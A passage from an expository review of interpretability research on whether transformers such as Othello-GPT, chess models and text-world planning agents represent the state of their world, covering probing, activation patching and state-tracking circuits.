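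With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board with a much simpler method, adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method, and removing a disc left 0.02. Li and colleagues' figures for untrained networks are a better baseline than Nanda and colleagues' own, because the latter's probe scored only about 35% on an untrained network, well below the 61.8% they got by always choosing the most likely state of each square.

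The labels suit the task because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn switches to the other player. Pengi's markers also depended on roles but covered only a few things, while Othello-GPT labels all 64 squares. A representation can therefore be organised around the current player and still cover the whole board.

### How the network computes the board

Othello-GPT has to derive each board from the list of moves in a few largely parallel steps. It can't update the board after each move for a whole game, as a conventional program would, because information passes through only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

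Nanda and colleagues traced some of those steps. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares have been played into the streams at later moves. A probe for empty squares was right 76.8% of the time before these heads and 98.9% just after them. Some heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's. The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted this signal for one disc, the network's predicted moves largely matched a board on which that disc had not flipped.

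Two other studies examined how the representation develops from layer to layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that in models with more layers, the linear encoding of the board generally gets stronger with depth, and that the network starts to use it about halfway through. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) finds fixed features such as the edges of the board in early layers and changes to discs in deeper ones. It also compares linear probes with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. The autoencoders separated the features better than the probes, which mainly found whatever helped to classify the squares. Autoencoders are also less vulnerable to a poor choice of variable, such as black and white, because they don't need labels from the researcher.

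Single neurons seem to follow local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that Lin and co-workers found in 2024. If the last move was on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent.

To look for such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth layer, where the network mainly computes legal moves, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced well-explained neurons with the corresponding trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

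They also switched off only the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to H3 legal. For squares outside the central 16, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do help the network predict the move when the pattern they seem to detect is present, but the probability usually didn't fall that far without them, so the network must have other ways to find the move.

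### Whether local rules count against a world model

Even if many small rules produce the board, the network seems to have a world model of the board's state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires only that a simple function can read the board from the activations, regardless of how the network arrived at it.

We should also expect local rules in the layers that compute the legal moves from the board, because the rules of Othello are local. A move to a corner is legal if, along one of three lines, a run of one to six opposing discs is followed by a disc of the player's own colour. That makes 18 possible patterns, and a network that checked for each of them separately would apply the rule exactly.

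The rules that update the board are more doubtful. The A4 rule, as Singh and colleagues state it, doesn't check the colours of B4 and C4 or whether there is a disc on D4. It gives the wrong result when the move on A4 trapped discs along some other line, and other parts of the network presumably correct the mistake. Singh and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found a more global mechanism for passing changes of ownership from move to move, so the network doesn't rely only on rules like this one. Still, its model of how the board changes may be a collection of approximations that work well together on ordinary games.

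The experiments with impossible boards cannot settle this, because the edit gives the network a finished board. They test only how the network predicts the next move from a board, and skip the step where it works out the board from the moves already played. Training without the C5 opening tests both steps, but only on games that are otherwise typical. Vafa and co-workers have used a model's behaviour to test whether it responds in the same way to different move sequences that lead to the same board.

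### Whether the task needs the whole board

Li, Cao and Cheung object that their levels of abstraction are hard to tell apart in Othello, because the set of legal moves almost determines the board state. A representation of only what the task needs would then be almost the same as a representation of the whole board.

Their objection is weaker late in the game. With five empty squares, there are at most 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of legal moves, but the other 59 squares can hold vastly more arrangements of discs. Many of the colours that don't affect the next move could affect a later one, so there is still some reason to represent them. But once the row, the column and both diagonals through a disc are full, no later move can flip that disc or use it to trap another. Its colour then affects only the final score, which the network never predicts, so a strictly task-specific representation could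 drop it.

Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where their probes first read all 64 squares correctly with the layer where the network's provisional predictions first matched the legal moves. From about move 30 on, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The researchers suggest that simpler shortcuts may suffice when nearly every empty square is a legal move.

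In these cases, the complete board appeared in a later layer, after the network had found the legal moves. The network had therefore encoded more than it needed for that prediction, probably including some discs that could never matter again. It still made some use of the board, though. When Nanda and colleagues edited discs in late positions, the predictions followed the edited board, with an average of 0.112 errors.

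The network may encode the extra discs because the same weights have to work for every position. A disc that is irrelevant in one game can determine which moves are legal in another, and a separate mechanism for working out which discs to ignore might take more computation than representing them all. The network also has spare capacity. Distinguishing a square's three states takes two directions, so the board's 64 squares need about 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, and the network only has to predict moves. A general-purpose language model has far more to represent and may not have room for a complete record of every situation described in its input.

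A more direct test would compare the probes' accuracy on discs that can still affect a legal move with their accuracy on discs that can't. If the network kept only what it needed, accuracy should be lower for the second group. Li and colleagues found that their probes were most accurate for squares that had been in their current state for some time but not too long, and they suggest that the network forgets older states. But old discs can still matter, since one that has stayed white for 20 moves may be about to trap three others.

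Othello-GPT provides less evidence than the box task about when a network works out the state. In the box task, the question comes only at the end, so one can test whether the model tracked the boxes before seeing the question. Othello-GPT has to predict the next move after every move, which is like getting a new question at each step. Its representation of the board could therefore be a running state or something it computes on demand for each prediction.

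### The model trained on championship games

Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the network on games between human experts. The board was much harder to recover from this copy, with about six wrong squares per board at best. Predicting expert moves is closer to playing well than predicting random legal moves, so the difference might mean networks that play well represent less of the board.

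Some researchers have argued that theory predicts this. They reason that a player trained only to maximise its reward has no reason to represent anything that does not affect which move is best, and that fully trained players should be value equivalent, however little of the board they represent. They imagine a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move, where the best player would learn only to press the button. They also point to chess endgame tables, which list the best move for every position with a few pieces but contain nothing that resembles a concept of chess.

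Their opponents reply that nobody trains real networks to this limit, partly because it would waste computing power. What a network represents then depends on which solutions training finds first, and we can't learn that from a theorem about perfect players. Many different networks can also produce the same perfect play, some by using a model of the board and others by relying on rules of thumb. Those who expect information to disappear accept part of this argument. They think most systems trained on complicated problems will keep much of what they know about the world, but small, specialised copies of them may not.

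Endgame tables are also a less relevant example than they seem, because a table receives the full position as input. A player that reads only the moves must reconstruct at least the parts of the position that its choice depends on.

The championship result does not help to decide this dispute, because the two networks' training data differed in both amount and kind. Li and colleagues trained one network on four-fifths of their 140,526 championship games. The network trained on random games learned from about 180 times as many, which could by itself explain why it represents the board better. Championship games also cover a narrower range of boards than random games, because experts repeat good openings and avoid bad positions.

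Both networks learned by predicting the next move in a transcript, not from reward. The championship network was trained to predict an expert's mistakes as well as winning moves, so the argument about reward-maximising players doesn't directly apply to it.

The network's errors also look more like incomplete learning than the loss of facts it didn't need. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time. A network that had dropped only irrelevant facts would not make such mistakes, because illegal moves never help to win and the experts in its training data never played them.

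Another experiment suggests that the championship network uses more of the board than the network trained on random games. Li and colleagues changed the represented state of one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the network's top move changed. In the random-game network, nearly all the influence came from the discs that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also mattered, as expected if a good move depends on the whole position. Expert play may therefore require a fuller representation of the board, which the championship network had too little data to learn.

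Researchers could separate these explanations by training a network on about 112,000 random games, the same number as the championship games used for training. If the board were as hard to recover from this network as from the one trained on championship games, the amount of data would be the likely cause.

### Chess from human games

Adam Karvonen, one of Singh's co-authors, built a chess model that provides a partial comparison, because it learned from millions of games between people. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes how he trained this transformer to predict the next character of a game's written record, without giving it the rules or pictures of the board. Linear probes could still recover which piece stood on each square, and editing the model's representation of the board changed its later moves.

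A network trained on human games can therefore form a good representation of the board, so the amount of data is the more likely explanation for the championship result. The comparison is imperfect because the game, the network and the players all differ. A chess board is also easier to track, since a move usually changes only two squares, whereas an Othello move can flip many discs.

Karvonen's model, which was trained on human games, also represented the players' skill, which is not part of the board state. Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so estimating their skill helps to predict the next character. The random Othello games involved no skill, so such an estimate would not have helped there.

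The state of a chess game includes more than the position of every piece, even if we ignore the players. A king can castle only if neither it nor the rook has moved, and a pawn that has just advanced two squares can sometimes be taken by a special capture, called *en passant*, but only on the next turn. The same arrangement of pieces can therefore allow different legal moves in different games, so a probe would have to recover these facts too before we could call a model's representation complete.

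## Probing language models that plan in text worlds

Othello-GPT and the chess model learned to predict moves without a target position to aim for. A language model that plans in a text world gets a goal and a description of the situation, so it may need only a few of the facts it reads. Researchers first looked for representations of such situations in models that had no goal.

### Beakers and rooms

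Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied BART and T5, transformers with an encoder that processes the input text and a decoder that writes a continuation. The texts came from Alchemy and TextWorld. Each Alchemy text lists the coloured liquid in each of several beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld generates games in which a player explores rooms, opens containers and picks things up.

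The researchers trained the models further on these texts, only to predict how they continue. They then trained linear probes on the encoder to classify statements such as "the chest is empty" as true or false. In TextWorld the probes had a third option, "unknown", because a player who has not opened a chest cannot know what it holds. The table gives the share of entities, and the share of whole situations, for which every statement came out right:

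| | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

Small errors add up quickly in the whole-state score. A probe that is right about each of seven beakers 75% of the time, with independent errors, gets all seven right in only 13% of texts. But the entity score for Alchemy is less impressive than it looks, because you would get 62.7% of the beakers right by assuming that nothing had changed. The evidence from TextWorld is stronger. Most of the probe's accuracy there seems to come from the models' general training, since it still scored 94.3% for entities when T5 had no further training on the games.

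In Alchemy, the probes recovered a beaker's final contents from the encoder's representations of the words that described its initial contents. This is possible because an encoder, unlike the language models in the box task, lets every position use later words as well as earlier ones. The same probes did little better than guessing the most common contents when applied to the words about a different beaker. The information was more spread out in TextWorld, where a probe could recover an object's state almost as well from mentions of another object.

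Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the models use this information. They took two Alchemy texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction that empties the first beaker and the other with one that empties the second. They replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker with those from the other text, which should make the model represent both beakers as empty. After this edit, 75.4% of the instructions that T5 wrote could be carried out with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% before.

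These results do not show whether a model represents facts that its task does not require. The next instruction in an Alchemy text could involve any beaker, so keeping track of all of them can help a model predict that instruction.

### A task that separates the levels

Li, Cao and Cheung designed a planning task called REPLACE to separate the facts a model needs from those it doesn't. Their model controls an agent that moves along a row of containers, picking up objects and putting them down. The prompt describes the starting arrangement, the goal arrangement and any actions already taken, and the model writes the remaining actions.

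In one example, the row consists of Bucket A, Basket A, Basket B, Crate A and Basket C. The agent started at Basket B and has moved one step left. It now has to pick up a letter from Basket A, fetch a key from Bucket A, take the beer from Basket B and put it into Crate A. Four other objects stay where they are. The agent loses points for every action that doesn't reach the goal, and more for an illegal one, so the best plan is the shortest.

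The three levels of abstraction from reinforcement learning require different facts in this task. A model-irrelevant abstraction, which Li, Cao and Cheung rename "world-irrelevant", must include every object's current and desired place. It can drop only the names of the containers, since no action depends on them. A Q∗-irrelevant abstraction must include what the agent needs to value each action: its position, the objects it holds, those in the container beside it, the next object to handle, and the containers it still has to visit. To choose the best action, the agent needs to know only the next object and whether that object is to the left, to the right, in the container beside it or in its hands.

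Li, Cao and Cheung built two datasets. GRIPPER has containers in a row, and COOK has food in a two-by-three grid of rooms. They tested several openly available models, first with two solved examples in the prompt and then after *fine-tuning* (further training on examples of a specific task). Meta's Llama2-13b solved 3.07% of the GRIPPER problems before fine-tuning and 88.30% after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. In COOK it went from 1.70% to 85.11%. The fine-tuned model also found the shortest plan in 84.02% of GRIPPER problems, so it had learned a policy close to the best one.

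### What the probes recovered

The probes were networks with two layers, and they read the last position before the model writes its next action. To compare facts that differ in how easy they are to guess, Li, Cao and Cheung report a *recovery rate*:

max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β) × 100%.

Here x is the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that the probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. The baseline β is the score of random guesses made in proportion to how common each answer is. If guessing scores 0.2 and the probe scores 0.6, the recovery rate is 50%. These are the rates for Llama2-13b on GRIPPER:

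| Fact | Levels that include it | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | complete state | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| Objects in each container now | complete state, model-irrelevant | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| Objects in each container at the end | complete state, model-irrelevant | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| Objects the agent must hold at the end | complete state, model-irrelevant | 6.6% | 6.3% |
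| Objects the agent holds now | complete state, model-irrelevant, Q∗ | 32.0% | 29.2% |
| Agent's position | complete state, model-irrelevant, Q∗ | 16.8% | 97.5% |
| Objects in the container beside the agent | Q∗ | 44.0% | 90.9% |
| Containers still to visit | Q∗ | 0.0% | 58.7% |
| Next object to handle | Q∗, π∗ | 11.6% | 79.6% |
| Where the next object lies | π∗ | 17.5% | 91.7% |

After fine-tuning, probes recovered most facts that bear on the agent's actions much better, but they could still barely recover the contents of containers in general. The same happened in COOK, where probes after fine-tuning recovered the agent's position at 99.1% and the current contents of the rooms at 10.1%.

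For another fine-tuned model, Llama3-8b, the average recovery rate on GRIPPER was 28.5% for the complete state, 30.6% for the model-irrelevant level, 73.0% for the Q∗ level and 87.8% for the π∗ level. The gap looks smaller than it is because the levels share some facts. The complete state includes the agent's position and the objects it holds, which are also in the Q∗ level, and its other four facts average only about 10%.

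One result, for what the agent is holding, does not fit this pattern. The agent needs this information because it can't put down an object it isn't holding. Li, Cao and Cheung list it among the facts the probes recovered successfully, but the recovery rate for Llama2-13b was only 29.2%, and fine-tuning did not improve it. Since 96.54% of the fine-tuned model's predictions obeyed the rules, the model presumably gets the information in some other way, perhaps from the list of earlier actions in its context.

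### Changing what the task needs

Some facts might be hard to recover because they are hard to encode, whatever the task. To check this, Li, Cao and Cheung made the objects' colours matter. The original problems sometimes mentioned colours, but the agent could ignore them. In the new version, the desired arrangement specified colours, and the agent could paint an object when it was beside the object's container.

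They fine-tuned one copy of Llama2-13b on each version, then probed both copies for whether a nearby object lacked a given colour, which determines whether the agent is allowed to paint it that colour. The recovery rate was 0% in the first copy and 37.7% in the second. For the colours of objects in general, the rate was close to zero in both, at 0% and 1.9%. I find this more convincing than the comparison between levels, because it involves the same kind of fact and changes only its use.

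They also tested whether training on less goal-directed actions would produce a more complete representation of the world. They added random legal moves that did not lead towards the goal to the action sequences used to fine-tune Llama3-8b. The average for the model-irrelevant level fell slightly, from 30.6% to 27.4%, and the average for the π∗ level fell from 87.8% to 72.1%. Adding random moves had weakened the model's representation of the task without producing a more general one.

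Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, reached a different conclusion about random behaviour. They fine-tuned Google's gemma2-9b on planning problems such as Blocksworld, in which an arm stacks blocks one at a time. They trained some copies on near-optimal plans and others on random walks, with the final state of each walk as the goal. The copies trained on random walks generally recovered the world model better, especially when the walks covered more of the possible states.

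The difference may depend on how many new situations the random behaviour adds. Emami and colleagues found that ordinary random walks often returned to a state they had just left, so they also created walks that never revisited a state. The detours in REPLACE may have often doubled back in the same way, showing the model few new situations.

The two studies also probed for different things in different places. Emami and colleagues appended a possible next action to the plan and applied linear probes to that action's tokens. They found that the activations encode whether the action is valid, along with some but not all facts about the state. Knowing whether an action is valid is useful for planning, so this finding is consistent with models representing mainly what the task needs. The probes could also separate valid from invalid actions in some models whose output probabilities separated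 them poorly, so a model may represent more than its output probabilities show.

### The missing facts at other positions

The low rates for the containers' contents come from probing only the last position before the next action. Li, Cao and Cheung also probed Llama2-13b's vectors at the positions where the prompt mentions each object. With these vectors alone, the recovery rate was 95.7% for which container holds the object, but only 42.5% for whether the object was beside the agent. Adding the vector from the last position raised the second rate to 92.1%.

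So the fine-tuned model still represents the arrangement of the objects. It seems to combine part of that arrangement with the agent's position when it needs to act, which would explain why a fact can be missing at one token and present at others. The high rate at the mentions is weak evidence that the model keeps a running state, because many objects never move and copying the opening description would often be enough, as in the box task. The model also processes that description before it reaches the desired arrangement, so its vectors there cannot single out the objects it will have to move.

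### Whether task needs explain the earlier conflicts

Li, Cao and Cheung use their results to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Othello-GPT needs the colours of the discs to predict legal moves, and a model that Jin and Rinard studied needed the positions of obstacles, so probes recovered both. Li, Cao and Cheung think Kim and Schuster had less success with the locations of objects because the abstraction that the task required did not include them.

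This explanation fits Othello but not Kim and Schuster's box task. In that task, the contents of the queried box are exactly what the model needs, so we can't tell from a wrong answer whether it drops facts it doesn't need.

The position of the probe may explain more. Li, Nye and Andreas read the state of each entity from the words that mention it, and Li, Cao and Cheung also recovered the locations of objects when they probed those words. The two studies appear to conflict only if we compare these results with the ones from the last position in REPLACE. Their models also differ, because the encoders in the 2021 study could update their vectors for an opening description to reflect later events, and a decoder can't.

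### A reasoning model in a visible grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B with no special training on their task. This open model from OpenAI writes out its reasoning before it answers. At each step it receives the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and chooses to move up, down, left or right. The grids range from 7×7 to 15×15 cells and from open rooms to mazes. As in REPLACE, the agent can consult a full description of the world whenever it acts.

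Each probe takes the model's activations at the last tokens of the prompt, before the model starts reasoning, and the coordinates of one cell. It classifies the cell as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produces a map. On 11×11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear probe 39.1%.

Arghal and colleagues take this gap to suggest that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. I don't think it does, because of how the linear probe receives the coordinates. If h is the activation vector and (x, y) the cell, the probe's score for "goal" is

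w·h + ux + vy + k.

Changing the grid changes only w·h, which shifts every cell's score by the same amount. If cell (2, 3) scores higher than cell (5, 5) in one grid, it scores higher in every grid, wherever the goal is. The linear probe would therefore fail even if the activations encoded the goal's coordinates linearly. A fairer test would train linear probes to predict the goal's row and column directly.

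The non-linear probe's recall, the share of true cases it labels correctly, was 72–100% for the agent and 83–99% for the goal, depending on the size of the grid. Recall was lower for walls. Precision for the agent and goal was low because the probe also gave these labels to neighbouring cells. Still, the cell it rated most probable was less than two steps from the true one on average, even in 15×15 grids.

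Some of the blur around the agent and the goal may come from the probe's training. Each grid has only one agent and one goal, but the researchers repeated examples of rare classes until all classes were equally common. Training a probe this way tends to make it predict rare classes too often. Probes trained for a single grid size had higher precision, but their recall was much lower on the larger grids.

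The study reports no comparison with an untrained network, so the overall accuracy is also hard to interpret. In the example grids in the prompts, every border cell is a wall. If all grids are like this, 40 of the 121 cells in an 11×11 grid are walls that a probe can identify from their coordinates and the grid size.

After the model had reasoned about its move, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the agent and goal became harder to locate. The next action, however, became easier to read. Arghal and colleagues trained another probe, a small transformer, to predict the next ten actions all at once from the same positions. Its best version predicted the first action correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after.

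The activations from before the reasoning worked better for longer plans. The probe predicted all of the first five actions correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps, and a probe can learn this pattern without finding a plan in the activations.

The researchers interpret these changes as a shift from representing the grid broadly towards representing the immediate choice. This resembles REPLACE, where the last position mostly encodes what the next actions require. But after the model reasons, its context also contains the written reasoning, which may state the next move. The model may have less need to encode the agent and the goal at that position because it has already used them.

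### Whether the agent acts on the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's actions with the best actions on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's actions were optimal on that map, as were 57.9% of the actions that were mistakes in the real grid. They conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

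Where the decoded map and the real grid differ, however, the agent's actions do not fit the map better than the grid, although they should if the agent relied on the map. On 7×7 grids, only 2.7% of actions were mistakes in the real grid, and about half of these (about 1.3% of all actions) were optimal on the decoded map. Based on figures in the study's appendix, about 8.6% of all actions were optimal in the real grid but not on the decoded map. On 15×15 grids, the two shares are nearly equal, at about 13% each. On small grids, the agent evidently has better information than the decoded map contains, which is unsurprising when the grid is still in its context.

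The researchers attribute the poorer fit to picking a single cell for the agent and another for the goal, which discards the probe's uncertainty. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the agent's actions than the real grid did. But any action is more likely to count as optimal when there are more candidates, so it would help to know how well random positions near the true ones perform.

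Patching gives a more direct test. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in 7×7 grids so that the best action changed. They then copied activations between the two versions at the grid tokens, at the changed cells alone, and at the positions where the probes had read the map. In 456 runs with a patch at a single layer, the model's action never changed.

Copying all the layers at once did change it, although the main text reports this only for the grid's tokens and the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, so this result does not show that the model uses the map at the probed positions. Arghal and colleagues think the relevant information is spread across layers, and they leave open whether the decoded map helps guide the agent or is a by-product of processing the grid.

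### How far the two studies agree

Both studies find that a language model's activations near the point of action emphasise facts that matter for the task. One study used models fine-tuned on the task and the other used a model that was only prompted, so fine-tuning alone is less likely to explain the effect. Both rely mainly on non-linear probes at a few positions, so neither can establish how much of the world state the network encodes overall.

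REPLACE provides better evidence about task-specific representation because Li, Cao and Cheung worked out in advance which facts each level requires, and their colour experiment changed what the task needed. But they did not intervene on the activations, and they say they cannot guarantee that the models use the abstractions they found. Arghal and colleagues intervened on activations, but their interventions at single layers failed, and their probes did not separate necessary facts from unnecessary ones.

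Some walls matter as much for the next move as the goal does, so the probe's weak recall of walls doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignores detail. Researchers could sort the walls by whether removing them would change the best move, then compare the probe's recall for the two groups. A model that simplifies mazes as people did in Ho and colleagues' experiments should better encode the walls that affect the best move. If recall were equally weak for both groups, the model would have a poor map at that position.

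The agent's behaviour also shows that irrelevant objects can influence it. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They suspect that the agent learned from texts about games to associate keys with progress, which would mean that training can make a model respond to facts its current task doesn't need.

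### Larger agents

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have probed a text-world agent larger than GPT-OSS-20B for the state of its world. Related work, such as *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, addresses other questions. That paper identifies attention heads that carry a model's next sub-goal while the model writes code.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper introduces a method that estimates which words an activation vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, averaged over many contexts. The method finds a small, changing set of concepts that the model uses for complex reasoning, such as a bug in code it has been given. Most of the model's features lie outside this set, so a fact about the world could be missing from the set and still be encoded elsewhere.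 For this reason, the method can't replace a probe for the complete state.

In REPLACE's smaller models without fine-tuning, the recovery rate for the agent's position rose from 3.7% in Pythia-70m to 57.2% in Phi3-3.8b and 75.7% in Phi3-17b. The rate for the containers' current contents rose only from 6.2% to 7.0% and 8.3%. The rate for the containers' names, which the task never requires, rose from 17.8% in the smallest model to 39.6% in the largest. More capable models may encode more of the information the task requires, along with some unnecessary details, but three small models from two families are too few to predict what a frontier agent represents.

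## How language models work out state when the whole history is in view

The models fine-tuned on REPLACE seemed to combine the arrangement of the objects with the agent's position only when they had to act. They could wait because the arrangement stayed in the prompt.

Suppose a model has read the inputs x₁, …, xₜ, and these inputs determine the present state of the world. Keeping a running state adds no information, because the model computes that state from the same inputs, but it may reduce later computation. The reduction may be large if the model will be asked about each of seven boxes, but if it will be asked only about Box 1, working out the other six is wasted effort.

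A recurrent network has to select what to keep before the question arrives, because no later step can recover a detail, such as the watch, that its fixed-size vector leaves out. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) contrasts this with transformers, which keep the whole history and often select the relevant parts only when they are needed.

This argument shows that a transformer can do without a running state, but not that trained models actually do, or that a network with a limited number of layers can always work out the answer.

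### No running state in the box task

Tang and colleagues trained probes at the last word before the answer. On Kim and Schuster's box texts, the local and mention probes did well, but the global probes did badly. The activations at that word therefore encode which objects the text has named, but mostly not which box each one is in. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from Meta, showed the same pattern.

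The local probes were less successful than their accuracy of nearly 0.9 suggests. In CodeLlama-13B, they found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and only 57% of their positive answers were correct. The model's own answers were also poor, partly because it often failed to identify empty boxes. It gave exactly the right contents in 1–23% of texts, depending on how many changes affected the queried box. Llama-3.1-70B was exactly right in 26–56% of texts with the same bare prompt and in 57–91% when the prompt included two solved examples. Tang and colleagues used the bare prompt for their probes, so we don't know what the larger model encodes when it does the task well.

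A model without a running state could still use successive layers to apply the changes one at a time once it reaches the question. In the example text, Box 1 first holds the peach, then the peach and the watch, and finally the apple as well. If the model worked through these stages in order, probes for the earlier contents should do best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues trained such probes and tested them on texts for which the model had answered the question correctly. The probes for earlier contents did best around the same layers as those for the final contents, so the model seems to gather the relevant changes in parallel.

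### Addresses and pointers

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how a model can find the right fact in a text it has already processed. In their stories, two characters each fill a different container with a drink, and a question asks what one of them believes a container holds. The model finds the answer in four steps:

1. As it processes the story, it gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which marks it as the first or second of its kind.
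2. At the word for each drink, it stores the IDs of the character and container that go with it. These serve as an address.
3. When the question names a character and a container, the model copies their IDs to the last position. They serve as a pointer, which attention heads match with the address to fetch the drink's own ID.
4. A second lookup uses the drink's ID to fetch the drink itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these lookups a *lookback*. One of their experiments separates the last two steps. In one story, the right answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned, after beer. In another, the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the last position from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied them after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea", so the copied activations contained the drink itself. When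 they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers the activations must have contained only something like "the first drink", which was beer in the coffee story.

Prakash and colleagues think models learn to store addresses because, during training, they process text without knowing what will come next, so it helps to file facts where they can look them up for any later question. The model therefore does some work in advance, but it doesn't have to revise what it has filed. Nobody refills a container in these stories, so they can't show what happens when a filed fact goes out of date.

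### Putting objects in and taking them out

Tang and colleagues studied texts in which facts do go out of date. They traced how CodeLlama-13B handles "Put the watch into Box 1" when the text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and found four groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

1. At the "1" in the instruction, heads in early layers record the watch's position in the order of objects.
2. At the "1" in the question, heads look back to the earlier "1" and fetch this information.
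3. At the final "the", other heads fetch it from the "1" in the question.
4. In later layers, a last group uses it to attend to the word "watch" and make that word a more likely answer.

The model retrieves the peach, which was in the box from the start, in much the same way. The two cases share many heads in the last two groups but few in the first two, although the heads that bind an object to its box do a similar job in both. The model therefore seems to fetch the peach and the watch separately, without first merging them into a new list for Box 1. Its mistakes are consistent with this. After a single "put" instruction, it gave the complete contents in only about 19% of texts, and it usually listed only the new objects or only the original ones.

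Removal is harder to trace because the model has to avoid naming an object. Tang and colleagues found that the model tags the object at the point where the instruction names it, and that this tag later makes the object a less likely answer. To test this, they trained probes to tell whether an object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it, then erased the information the probes used from the activations. Erasing this information at the object's name made the model list the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect on the removed object, although probes could read the tag there too.

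The tag that matters therefore marks an object as removed without specifying the box. This works in the original texts because no object is ever in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it should fail, and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object:

| Text | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
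| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

CodeLlama often leaves objects out anyway, so the tag may not explain all of these errors. But erasing the tag restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's failures on the first kind of text and 73% on the second. The first kind is also a slightly unfair test, since a person might assume the instruction to remove the hat from the wrong box was a mistake and still remove the hat.

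On the third kind, erasing the tag fixed only 24% of CodeLlama's failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to put the two instructions in the right order, which erasing a tag can't help with. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this mistake, so it must use something besides an unordered tag to let a later instruction override an earlier one.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

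An instruction can also move objects without naming them. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. They then gave an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, and asked what Box R contains.

The model could update its record of both boxes straight after the swap. Or it could leave the original record alone and apply the swap when it answers, treating the question about Box R as a question about Box S. Oh and Demberg call the second option *retrieval conditioned rebinding*. With k for the number of a box in the opening description, and i and j for the swapped boxes, the model replaces k with

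ρ(k) = j if k = i, i if k = j, and k otherwise,

and then fetches whatever the opening description put in box ρ(k).

Activation patching favoured this option, since information about the sock reached the answer directly from the word "sock" in the opening description, without passing through an updated Box R. Patching the colon just before the answer also had a stronger effect than patching the full stop after the swap. Oh and Demberg found that 38 of the 672 attention heads in Google's Gemma2-9B were enough to choose the right object in 89% of texts. The full model was always right, while random sets of 38 heads were right in 34% of texts, about the rate expected from guessing among three objects.

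The model probably still does part of the work before the final position, since information about the two swapped boxes passed through several words between the swap and the answer. The results also held with more boxes and with an extra swap added as a distractor. But if several swaps affect the same box, the model has to apply several replacements in the right order, which is harder.

### Combining changes in pairs

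Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this harder problem and found a different method. They trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations, each rearranging three or five objects. After every permutation, the model had to output the order of all the objects. Most of the models were versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model.

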